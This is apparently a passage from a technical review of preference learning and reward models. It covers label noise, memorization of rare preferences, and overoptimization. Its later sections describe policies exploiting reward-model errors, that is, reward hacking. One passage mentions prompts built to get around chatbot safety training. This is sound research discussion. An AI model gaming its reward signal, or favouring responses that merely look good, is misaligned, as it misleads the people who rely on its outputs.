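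The robust loss is unbounded because it uses the logistic form. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the same correction also works for IPO's squared loss. The corrected squared loss has a finite target for h, which rises from 1/(2β) to 1/(2β(1 − 2e)). With β = 0.1 and e = 0.2, the target goes from 5 to 8.3. This limits how far training can push h on a pair, though a model that memorizes a wrong label would still end up further wrong than without the correction.

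### How the corrections perform

The robust loss did very well in Chowdhury and colleagues' tests. They trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, with 40 percent of the labels flipped. A separate classifier scored how positive the reviews were, with a maximum of 1. After 1,000 steps, DPO scored 0.88, label smoothing 0.83 and the robust loss 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. When they instead trained reward models and then policies, the ordinary loss scored 0.78, label smoothing 0.87 and the robust loss 0.94.

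These were favorable conditions. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, which GPT-2 presumably represents well. They also knew the flip rate, whereas developers have to estimate it. And training ran for only 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes over the data, so it didn't matter much that the loss has no lower limit.

A later comparison was less favorable. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from a three-billion-parameter Llama model on three preference datasets. The table gives average accuracy in percent on new pairs from the same sources and on RewardBench. The last row shows their own method, in which two reward models check each other's training data.

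| Training | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry loss | 72.6 | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Label smoothing | 72.6 | 69.9 | 61.9 |
| Robust loss | 74.1 | 70.0 | 62.3 |
| Two reward models | 76.9 | 74.2 | 68.2 |

Label smoothing and the robust loss each gained about two points when 20 percent of the labels were flipped. At 40 percent, where a correction should matter most, they did slightly worse than the ordinary loss. At that flip rate, the robust loss weights every pair's gradient by at least 2, compared with at most 1 for the ordinary loss, so memorization may have cancelled the benefit. The large weights also make the loss more sensitive to which labels happened to flip. The experiment doesn't show which of these was the cause.

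Label smoothing can help even when the labels are right. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model only on the tenth of HH-RLHF with the clearest preferences. The training loss quickly fell to zero while the validation loss rose, which they attribute to the model learning surface patterns. With soft labels the loss couldn't reach zero, and performance on validation pairs improved significantly.

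Asking annotators how strong their preference is can also give margins a finite target. In the loss that Afsharrad and colleagues used, a label of "slightly better" fits only a limited range of margins. They compared this loss with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, without adding any noise. When the Bradley-Terry model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, the margin averaged 3.8 points and reached as much as 20. Their model's wrong margins averaged 0.5 and never exceeded 2.5. The two models' scores are on different scales, so the ratio between their errors means little, but under the Bradley-Terry formula, a wrong margin of 20 gives the worse response a nearly 100% chance of being preferred.

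### Finding the wrong labels

Developers can also try to identify the wrong labels and remove or reverse them, instead of changing the loss for every pair. To do this, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the ten reward margins for every pair. The average was negative for about 25 percent of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average gave a higher reward to the answer the labeler had rejected, even though they had trained on that label.

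In one such pair, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the labeler preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. The pair's average margin was −5.9. As a broader check of the method, GPT-4 relabeled the validation pairs. It agreed with 96 percent of the original labels in the group with the highest margins, 54 percent where margins were near zero, and 16 percent in the group with the lowest. Reward models trained only on the fifth of the data with the lowest margins did worse than guessing on validation pairs, and reversing those labels improved the models.

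This is good evidence that many of the lowest-ranked labels are wrong, but it doesn't show that 25 percent of all labels are. A negative margin only means the models disagree with the labeler, and the models make mistakes too. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the unaltered HH-RLHF data with the ordinary loss disagreed with 32 percent of the labels on new pairs from that dataset. GPT-4 isn't an independent check either, since it may share the reward models' bias toward long or polished answers.

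Later papers have nevertheless cited the figure as a noise rate. Im and Li say that HH-RLHF contains about 25 to 30 percent inherent noise, and Zhang and colleagues say 20 to 30 percent, both citing Wang and colleagues. Some estimates for open preference datasets go up to 40 percent. Such figures depend heavily on assumptions. For example, Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63 percent of the time. If the researchers were always right, 37 percent of the crowdworkers' labels were wrong. If both groups made independent errors at the same rate, the error rate was 24.5 percent. If some disagreements reflected real differences in what people want, the error rate was lower still.

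A reward model that selects its own training data can reinforce its mistakes by discarding the labels that contradict them. The method of Zhang and colleagues uses two models to reduce this risk. In each batch, each model selects the pairs on which its loss is lowest, usually 70 or 80 percent of the batch, and the other model trains on them. Before each pass through the data, the method sorts the pairs from the largest reward margin to the smallest, so that both models learn the clear cases first and stay at a similar level.

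With 40 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF flipped, this method raised the RewardBench score from 64.4 to 74.4. A single model filtering its own data reached 67.6, so self-selection helped, but using a second model helped much more. With no added flips, the method's advantage over ordinary training was slightly larger, at 11 points. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the original data contains many unreliable labels. Part of the gain could also come from something other than removing wrong labels, such as presenting easy pairs first.

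Voting and mutual checking both rely on the models making different mistakes, but reward models trained on the same data tend to learn the same shortcut. If both of the company's models scored by length, the 300 exceptions would have the highest losses in both. They would then be filtered out of the training data for both models, leaving no evidence against the shortcut. A minority's preferences can be filtered out in the same way.

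A small set of trusted labels provides information that the noisy data lacks. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use one to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. They work with simpler feedback than preference pairs, in which a user marks a single response as good or bad, for example by clicking "like". For each response x, a network estimates two error rates: μ, the chance that a good response gets a bad mark, and ν, the chance that a bad one gets a good mark. If r is the observed mark, 1 for good and 0 for bad, the corrected value is

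(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With both rates at 0.2, a good mark becomes 1.33 and a bad one −0.33. These values are outside the usual range, but they average out to the true mark. The network learns the rates by matching corrected responses to trusted ones using optimal transport, which pairs the two sets so that the total difference in meaning and marks is as small as possible. The estimated rates for a response therefore depend on trusted labels for similar responses.

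Pan and colleagues then train the reward model with a corrected loss that uses these rates. When both rates equal e for every response, this loss has the same form as the robust loss. They prove that it is unbiased if the estimated rates are correct, and they report that it produces better reward models than earlier correction methods. But with a logistic loss, the corrected loss also has no lower limit, so a large network could still memorize individual marks even if the error rates were known exactly. With a squared loss, which their framework also allows, the target is finite.

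Because the rates can vary between responses, this approach can correct some systematic errors, such as a tendency to approve of long answers. The proof requires μ + ν to be below 1 for every response, so a good response must be more likely to get a good mark than a similar bad one. A strong shared bias can violate this condition. If users approve of 80 percent of confident false answers on some subject but only 70 percent of hesitant true ones, a good mark on that subject is evidence that the answer is false.

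The trusted set also has to include the cases that the bias affects. A random sample of 200 of the company's pairs would contain about six exceptions to the length rule, which may be enough to reveal the problem but not to estimate how often labelers get such pairs wrong. Choosing pairs in which the shorter answer might be better would work well, but only if somebody already suspected that length was biasing the labels.

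### Learning from a supervisor that makes systematic errors

If no one can supply trusted labels, the model has to do better than its supervisors using only their labels and what it learned in pretraining. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model can do this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The small model tended to fail on the same kinds of example, so its mistakes were not random.

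"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tests how accurate a large model becomes when it is trained on a small model's labels, some of which are wrong. On ordinary language tasks, the large model sometimes closed more than half of the gap between the small model's accuracy and the accuracy the large model reaches with correct labels. For reward models trained on ChatGPT's preference data, it closed only about 10 percent of the gap, and rarely more than 20. At 10 percent, if the small model was right 65 percent of the time and the large model could reach 75 percent with correct labels, the large model would reach about 66 percent. Fine-tuning the large model on the text of the responses first, without labels, improved the result.

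A strong pretrained model may learn its supervisor's mistakes even when it could learn to judge the answers better. When those mistakes are predictable, the model can lower its loss by learning to predict them. Randomly flipped labels are much easier to overcome because the correct rule still matches more labels than any other rule.

Better labeling can reduce such errors before training, which may be why Liu and colleagues' reward model gained more from annotators who used search engines and other tools than from those who only read the responses. Someone who only reads two answers may prefer the one that sounds more authoritative. Looking up the facts can correct this mistake, while asking more people to only read the answers would repeat it.

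## When memorizing is needed: rare values and real disagreement

A label that contradicts the rest of a dataset may be a mistake, but it may also be the only evidence about a rare kind of case. A reward model that does not fit such labels learns fewer mistakes, but it will probably get the rare cases wrong when they come up again.

### Feldman's long-tail argument

Feldman made this argument for classifiers in general. He treats data as a mixture of many kinds of case, just as a collection of bird pictures contains many species in many poses. All cases of one kind have the same label, but the learner can't infer that label from the labels of other kinds. The frequency of each kind is also unknown to the learner.

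Suppose a kind of case appears once among n training examples. If it makes up about one in n of all cases, it will probably come up again, and a learner that remembered its label will get it right. If it is far rarer, remembering the label neither helps nor hurts. A single example doesn't show which is true, so the learner does best to remember the label.

One of Feldman's examples shows how much accuracy a learner can lose by refusing to memorize. The learner gets 10,000 training examples with yes-or-no labels. Half of all cases belong to 5,000 kinds that each make up one case in 10,000. The other half belong to 50 million kinds that each make up one case in 100 million. About 6,840 kinds appear exactly once in the training data, and 1,840 of them come from the more common group. Those 1,840 kinds account for 18.4 percent of future cases. A learner that ignores single examples has to guess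 on these cases and gets half of them wrong, which raises its error rate from 34.2 to 43.4 percent. Most of the labels it ignores are useless because they come from the rarer group, but ignoring them does not improve its accuracy.

The general result is a lower limit on the error rate:

error ≥ best achievable error + τ × (number of single examples the learner gets wrong)

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

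Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind, and τ is the frequency we should expect of a kind that has appeared exactly once. In the example, τ is about 0.27/n. Feldman also worked out a more realistic case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In that case, guessing on single examples adds 4 points to an error rate of 8.5 percent. If no kinds have a frequency near 1/n, guessing adds almost no error. It is hard to know which case preference data resembles, because the kinds that matter are groups of examples the network treats as alike, and these may not match human categories.

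Wrong labels weaken the argument for memorizing, but fitting a label is still the best choice as long as it is more likely right than wrong. The loss from not fitting it is the original loss multiplied by the difference between those two probabilities. With 16 percent of labels wrong, that difference is 0.68, so the 9.2 points in the first example become 6.3. If a kind appears many times, however, the mistake can be detected from its other labels, and memorizing the wrong label can only do harm.

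Feldman and a colleague tested the theory on image networks in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Removing the memorized examples from the training data significantly lowered accuracy on new pictures. They also found many test pictures that a network got right only because it had memorized one similar training picture.

### Rare situations and small groups

Rare moral situations fit Feldman's argument well. Suppose one user in a dataset wants help writing to a dying relative who has asked not to discuss the illness. The labeler prefers the draft that leaves out the prognosis, although labelers elsewhere prefer fuller and franker answers. A model that memorizes this label may handle the next such letter correctly. If the model already learned enough about such letters in pretraining, it can infer the label without memorizing it.

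The preferences of a small group raise a different problem, because its members may send the same prompts as everyone else. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Its developers ask users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

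Suppose 1,000 students each choose between an answer that mentions the grant and one that doesn't. Of these, 800 have a high income and don't want the information, and 200 have a low income and do. In each group, 16 percent mistakenly choose the answer they don't want.

| Students | Chose the answer without the grant | Chose the answer with the grant |
|---|---|---|
| 800 with high income | 672 | 128 by mistake |
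| 200 with low income | 32 by mistake | 168 |

A method that discards surprising labels removes everything in the last column, which is 128 mistakes and 168 real preferences. It keeps the 32 mistakes that agree with the majority. The remaining labels are unanimous, so the reward model also becomes more confident.

Keeping and memorizing the labels would not help much either, because a new prompt from a low-income student looks like any other unless the student mentions money. Siththaranjan and colleagues call a factor like the student's income "hidden context" because it affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input. They proved that, with unlimited data and evenly sampled comparisons, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their average probability of beating another answer. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that can give voters a reason to misreport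 their preferences.

Such a ranking ignores how much each person cares. If mentioning the grant helps a low-income student by 20 points and hurts a high-income student by 1, students gain 3.2 points on average. If it helps the low-income student by only 1 point, they lose 0.6 on average. Both cases produce the same labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. They add that giving more weight to strong preferences isn't always desirable, since it could let a few people with extreme views decide the outcome.

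### How much disagreement is error

Datasets with several labels per pair show how often people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. After excluding pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found opposing preferences in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs.

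Three of the researchers then read 50 such pairs from each dataset and judged why people had disagreed, often giving several causes for one pair. The most common cause was how long and detailed the answers were, at 38 percent in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth of disagreements in each. Errors in the chatbots' answers, which some annotators may have missed or thought unimportant, contributed to 14 and 24 percent, respectively. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste. But their method can't rule out careless choices, because even when there is a plausible reason to prefer either answer, the annotator may not have chosen for that reason.

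Evidence from people who rated the same thing more than once is less favorable to that conclusion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where a user's scores for an identical prompt and answer differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One user had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that the user had no real preference in 57 percent of the cases and had formed one on the spot in another 32 percent. These percentages describe only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how many of PRISM's labels are meaningless.

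The two studies are compatible if many people have real but weak tastes. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same answer again in 74 percent of cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 59 percent where they had called it slightly better. The second figure comes from 29 comparisons and isn't far above chance.

People may also have to choose between two answers they would accept. The year of Malaysia's independence, for example, could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three answers to questions drawn from local online discussions, with three people judging each question. On 79 percent of the 107 questions, at least two people accepted more than one of the answers. This is weaker evidence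 of shared viewpoints than it seems, because participants accepted 65 percent of all answers, and accepting answers independently at random at that rate would have produced a figure of about 80 percent. The written reasons are better evidence, since some gave coherent local or practical grounds for a losing answer.

Removing unreliable annotators can also change which judgments the data supports. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Excluding the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The researchers treat this as a sign that noise biases the verdicts. Alternatively, annotators who rate nearly everything as very harmful may look consistent because their ratings have little room to vary, so excluding inconsistent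 annotators would partly remove a more permissive point of view.

### Predicting a spread of rewards

Standard reward models don't reflect this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that the models' reward margins were about as large for contested pairs as for pairs on which people agreed, even when the models were trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority label.

In distributional preference learning, the method Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If the labeler prefers response a to response b, the loss is

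loss = −log Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and its value is the probability that a score drawn for a is higher than one drawn for b. The categorical version instead assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores.

The model can learn the spread from comparisons because a contested response wins about as often against good responses as against bad ones. Suppose half the labelers judge only helpfulness and half only harmlessness. The first group ranks detailed instructions for a crime above nearly every other answer, while the second ranks them below nearly all of them. The instructions then win about half their comparisons whatever the alternative, which no single score can explain. If their score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, they win 46 percent of the time against a good answer with a mean of 1, and 54 percent against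 a poor one with a mean of −1. If the good and poor answers each have a standard deviation of 0.5, the good one still beats the poor one 99.8 percent of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where some labelers chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They measured the share of variation in scores that was due to the responses rather than to hidden context. It was 89 percent for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels, 77 percent for one trained only on the harmlessness labels, and 53 percent for one trained on both. The drop revealed the conflict, even though the training data didn't include which instructions each labeler had followed.

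They also used prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, each with one safe and one harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful response higher 25 percent of the time. The categorical model did so 32 percent of the time when they compared average scores, but 13 percent when they compared the bottom 1 percent of each response's range of scores. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model. They did not train a policy on the scores.

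Using the low end of the range avoids contested answers, whichever side is right. This helps when the contested answer explains how to commit a crime, but it could also favor a bland answer over a frank one that a few people dislike. Random mistakes also widen the range, so its width doesn't show why labels conflict. If a situation appears in only one comparison, the data can't show any conflict about it.

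Results on ordinary disagreements are more modest. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model rates a contested pair as more divisive than an agreed one, where guessing gives 50 percent. Standard reward models scored 40 to 49 percent. The mean-and-spread loss above scored 55 percent on MultiPref and 57 percent on HelpSteer2, but it predicted annotators' choices much less accurately than a standard model. Their own version, which also learns from ties and from how strongly each annotator preferred an answer, scored 62 and 58 percent with no loss of accuracy.

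### Reward models for individual people

If a developer knows who gave each label, the reward model can learn different preferences for different people. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each user as a weighted mixture of a few typical sets of preferences. The model learns these sets from everyone's data, so for a new user it needs to learn only the weights.

On a dataset of summaries, this method predicted new users' choices with 91.6 percent accuracy after ten comparisons from each, while earlier methods scored about 55 percent. However, the labels were artificial. One group always preferred the longer summary and the other the shorter one, so a few comparisons were enough to tell which group a user belonged to. On real choices between generated images, the method was only 2 to 2.5 percent more accurate than a leading model that ignores differences between people.

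*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains a separate reward model for a minority group and reverses the usual filter by dropping the pairs on which a general reward model agrees with the group, since they contain nothing specific to it. It also gives less weight to the pairs with the largest disagreements, to avoid making the new model too biased. This may limit the influence of mistakes, but it weakens the evidence for what is most distinctive about the group.

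### Combining memorized examples

Memorized examples can be useful in situations unlike any single one of them. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, proved this for linear models, whose output is the sum of the contributions of separate features. If each rare feature appears once, mostly alongside common ones, the model can estimate the rare feature's contribution by subtracting those of the common features, and can then handle new combinations of rare features. For a combination of t rare features, the expected squared error grows roughly as t times the variance of the label noise.

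They also tested neural networks on a task in which each example contains three images, mostly handwritten digits, and the label is the sum of their values. They added ten unfamiliar characters with values from 0 to 9, each of which appeared once in training. The test examples contained two of these characters together, which never happened in training. A network that processed each image separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18 when it memorized the training data. With a strong penalty on large weights, it no longer memorized everything, and its test loss rose to 2.87, although its training loss was only 0.02. A network that mixed the three images from its first layer had a test loss of about 23 with or without the penalty.

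This result probably applies only partly to preferences. A reward model might learn from one comparison that grieving people dislike bulleted lists and from another that a legal deadline should come first, then apply both to a bereaved user with a deadline. But a sum reveals the exact value of the unfamiliar character, while a preference label shows only which response is better. The test also reused the same character images, and the values were always combined by addition. People's preferences often interact. For example, someone may like both humor and frankness but not want a joke with bad news. Zhou and colleagues warn that memorization can hurt when rare features have wrong labels or accompany other features by coincidence, and preference data has both problems.

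### A label without its reason

The main objection to relying on memorized labels is that they don't contain the reasons for people's choices. In the letter to the dying relative, the labeler may have preferred the draft without the prognosis because it respected the relative's wishes, because it was shorter, or out of a belief that bad news never belongs in a letter. All three reasons give the same label, but they imply different responses to a patient who asks for a full account of their own prognosis. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes the same criticism of pairwise comparisons and adds that they don't show whether the reason was valid.

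Feldman's model avoids this difficulty by assuming that all cases of a kind share a label and that the learner's prediction for one carries over to the others. The benefit of memorizing shrinks as that carry-over weakens. A network may also apply the label to the wrong cases, such as every letter about illness. Or it may recognize the training pair by an odd phrase, just as the linear reward model memorized an exception by its private mark and still ranked new exceptions by length. The long-tail argument is therefore a good reason to keep a surprising label, but it doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the right thing from that label.

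### Telling a mistake from a rare value

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide a label into parts that different kinds of extra data can separate:

label = true answer + difficulty of the item + annotator's stable tendency + momentary noise

In this model, the true answer to a subjective question can differ between people. A single anonymous label combines that answer with the item's difficulty, the person's tendencies and momentary noise, and doesn't show how much each contributed. Asking the same person again helps isolate the noise, and asking several people about the same item helps separate its difficulty from their individual tendencies.

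Repeat labels would help in the Pell Grant example. The developers could ask the 296 students with surprising labels to choose again instead of discarding those labels. If mistakes are independent, about 141 of the 168 low-income students would repeat their choice, but only about 20 of the 128 high-income students who had chosen by mistake would do so. Real preferences would then make up 87 percent of the repeated labels, up from 57 percent. Rarer preferences need more repeats. If only 2 percent of students wanted the information, real preferences would make up 10 percent of the surprising labels at first, 36 percent after one repeat and 75 percent after two.

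This check misses mistakes that agree with the majority, such as those of the 32 low-income students. It also misses consistent misunderstandings. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, and each may apply their own meaning consistently.

Knowing who gave each label helps distinguish a group's preference from mistakes. A shared preference would produce surprising labels from the same people across many pairs, while mistakes would be scattered among all annotators. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) urged researchers to release each annotator's labels separately, with identifiers, instead of only the combined result. Identifiers are less useful when each person labels only a few pairs, and collecting them can conflict with privacy.

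Stated reasons can help too, especially if annotators review them later. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to decide whether one sentence follows from another and to explain each label. At least a month later, the annotators judged all the explanations anonymously and rejected 11 percent of their own. Discarding labels for which the annotator no longer stood by any of their explanations raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement. The 500 items still kept an average of 1.5 different labels each, down from 1.76, so much of the variation was not error by the annotators' own standards. The researchers deliberately chose items on which people disagree, so these proportions don't apply to ordinary data. Standard automatic error detectors were much worse than people at finding the rejected labels.

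Asking preference annotators to choose a reason from a short list may not be enough. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) offered reasons such as "more helpful" or "more concise", and found only a weak link between the chosen reasons and agreement, just short of statistical significance. Annotators who went back and forth between the two responses disagreed significantly more often, so reading behaviour may reveal uncertainty that the label does not show. A free-text reason takes longer to write, but developers could ask for one only when a label is surprising. In the Pell Grant example, that would mean 296 explanations instead of 1,000. A student who wrote "I need to know how to pay for this" would have given the reward model's developers information they could not get from any number of repeated labels.

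## What happens when a model is trained against a partly memorized reward

A reward model's accuracy is an average over ordinary responses, but policy training searches for the responses with the highest scores. If the reward model badly overrates a small share of responses, its average accuracy hardly changes, yet policy training is likely to find those responses. Memorization can produce such errors because a single comparison can push a score up without limit, and a new response that shares the feature the model uses to identify a memorized pair may get the same inflated score.

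### A reward model that is right 99 percent of the time

Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores 99 percent of them exactly right. The other 1 percent contain an odd phrase that the reward model memorized from one mislabeled pair, and it gives each of them a score of 4, although on average they are no better than the rest. The reward model picks the better of two random responses 99 percent of the time.

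The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N responses and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The table shows the average result.

| Responses sampled | Score of the chosen response | Its true quality | Chance that it is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 10% |
| 20 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 18% |
| 100 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 63% |
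| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 97% |

True quality peaks at around 20 samples and then falls, while the score keeps rising. A set of 100 responses has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one incorrectly scored response, and only about one in 30,000 correctly scored responses would score higher than that one.

With 10,000 samples, true quality recovers to about 1.1, because the errors never score above 4 and a few excellent responses do. The outcome depends on the upper tails of the two groups' scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work this out for questions with right and wrong answers. If both groups' scores follow bell curves, and correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy can rise at first but eventually falls to zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best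 correct one at roughly

N = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

If correct answers score 1 point higher on average, this happens at about 260 samples when the standard deviations differ by 0.3, and at about 23 when they differ by 0.4. A small change in how widely the errors vary can therefore greatly change the number of samples, yet it would hardly show up in a test of average accuracy.

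Yano and colleagues also propose a way to stop sampling in time. It fits two bell curves to the scores without using labels, and assumes that the curve with the higher average represents the correct answers. That assumption would fail in the example above, where the errors have the higher average score.

### Overfitting and overoptimization

A held-out test can reveal an overfitted reward model before anyone trains a policy. In the example, such a test would show 99 percent accuracy. Overoptimization appears only once the policy moves towards responses that were rare in the test set.

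One way to detect overoptimization is to score the policy with a second reward model that it isn't trained against. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model and checked its progress with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second.

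This check works well for memorized errors because each pair appears in only one half. It would miss a shortcut that can be learned from either half.

### Measuring the decline

In 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* measured the decline with human judges. The team trained several policies against an early version of its reward model, varying the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written reference summaries. Policies that had moved a little wrote better summaries than the starting model. With further movement, quality fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

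The team also used best-of-N sampling to choose summaries by ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts words shared with a reference summary. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the reward models.

Human judgments were too expensive for a systematic study, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a model. They treated InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard, which they called "gold", and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and optimized policies against them. With d as the square root of the policy's divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score followed two simple curves:

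best-of-N: gain = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d (α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial improvement and β the later decline. Both are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty strength, which is also written β. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher.

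More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced the decline, though the constants changed less regularly with data than with model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

Gao and colleagues also checked whether the reward models needed more training steps. Four passes over the same data gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over four times as much data gave a substantially better score. Repeating the data gives a model more opportunity to memorize it but adds no information about what people prefer. The repetition did no harm, possibly because the labels always favored the response with the higher gold score and so contained no random errors to memorize.

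The experiment doesn't capture flaws in the labelers' own judgment, because the gold model stands in for the labelers. A fall in the gold score shows only that the smaller reward model has diverged from them. If labelers prefer answers that merely look good, a policy can exploit that too, and the gold score will keep rising.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* addresses how far a policy should move for a given amount of data, a question Gao and colleagues left open. It concludes that the divergence should grow like the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt. A smaller divergence gives up possible improvement, and a larger one risks overoptimization. In best-of-N sampling, the divergence is about log N − 1, so ten times as many comparisons would justify sampling at most about ten times as many responses. When random noise reversed a third of the labels,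 the law for peak quality still explained about 95 percent of the variation.

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The reinforcement learning formula also fit these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and those kept closer to the starting model, exaggerated length more.

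### Why a low average error is not enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model with a low enough average error on its training distribution guarantees a good policy, provided that every possible response has some chance of appearing in the data. But the rarer the rarest response is, the lower the error has to be. For any fixed level of error above zero, there is some data distribution on which a reward model can meet that level and still produce a bad policy. Similar failures remain possible when training penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model.

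The number of possible responses to a prompt is so large that no real reward model comes close to meeting the condition. It is more useful to ask how much damage a given error can do when the policy moves only a limited distance from the starting model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the error as ε², the average squared difference between the reward model's score and the true reward over the starting model's responses. They prove that best-of-N sampling can lose true reward roughly in proportion to √N × ε.

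Suppose the reward model is wrong on only one response in N. Its error on those responses can be as large as √N × ε without raising the average squared error above ε². With ε = 0.1 and N = 100, the error can be as large as one point. A set of N samples has about a 63 percent chance of including at least one such response.

No other method can avoid the problem entirely. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any method that relies on the reward model loses at least

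¼ × √(C × ε²)

compared with a good target policy. C measures how well the starting model covers that policy's responses. If the target policy always gives a response that the starting model gives one time in 100, C is 100. A reward model can therefore safely help a policy choose among responses the starting model already gives fairly often, but its scores are much less reliable as a guide to rare ones.

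### What staying close to the starting model does

Gao and colleagues found that RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model worked like early stopping in their experiments. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and a stronger penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

The form of the penalty also matters. Under the usual KL penalty, a response's starting probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), which grows exponentially with the score r. In the example with 1 percent errors, the best β is about 0.9. An error that scores 4 then gets a multiplier of 85, compared with 9 for a genuinely good response that scores 2. Errors make up 32 percent of the policy's responses, and average true quality is 0.76. If β falls to 0.5, errors make up 80 percent of responses.

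Huang and colleagues recommend a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the square of the relative change in a response's probability. With this penalty, the multiplier rises linearly with the score and is zero below a cutoff. At the best setting in the same example, an error's multiplier is less than three times that of a response scoring 2, and average true quality is 1.40. Taking the best of 20 gives a slightly higher average, 1.53. All these figures assume the best setting, which a developer who sees only the scores would not know.

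Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right penalty strength, their method matches the limit above up to a constant factor. In some cases, the KL penalty fails to do this at any strength. Once the strength of their method's penalty is fixed, drawing more samples doesn't weaken the guarantee. In tests on grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-N sampling rose and then fell as N grew, while accuracy under their method levelled off.

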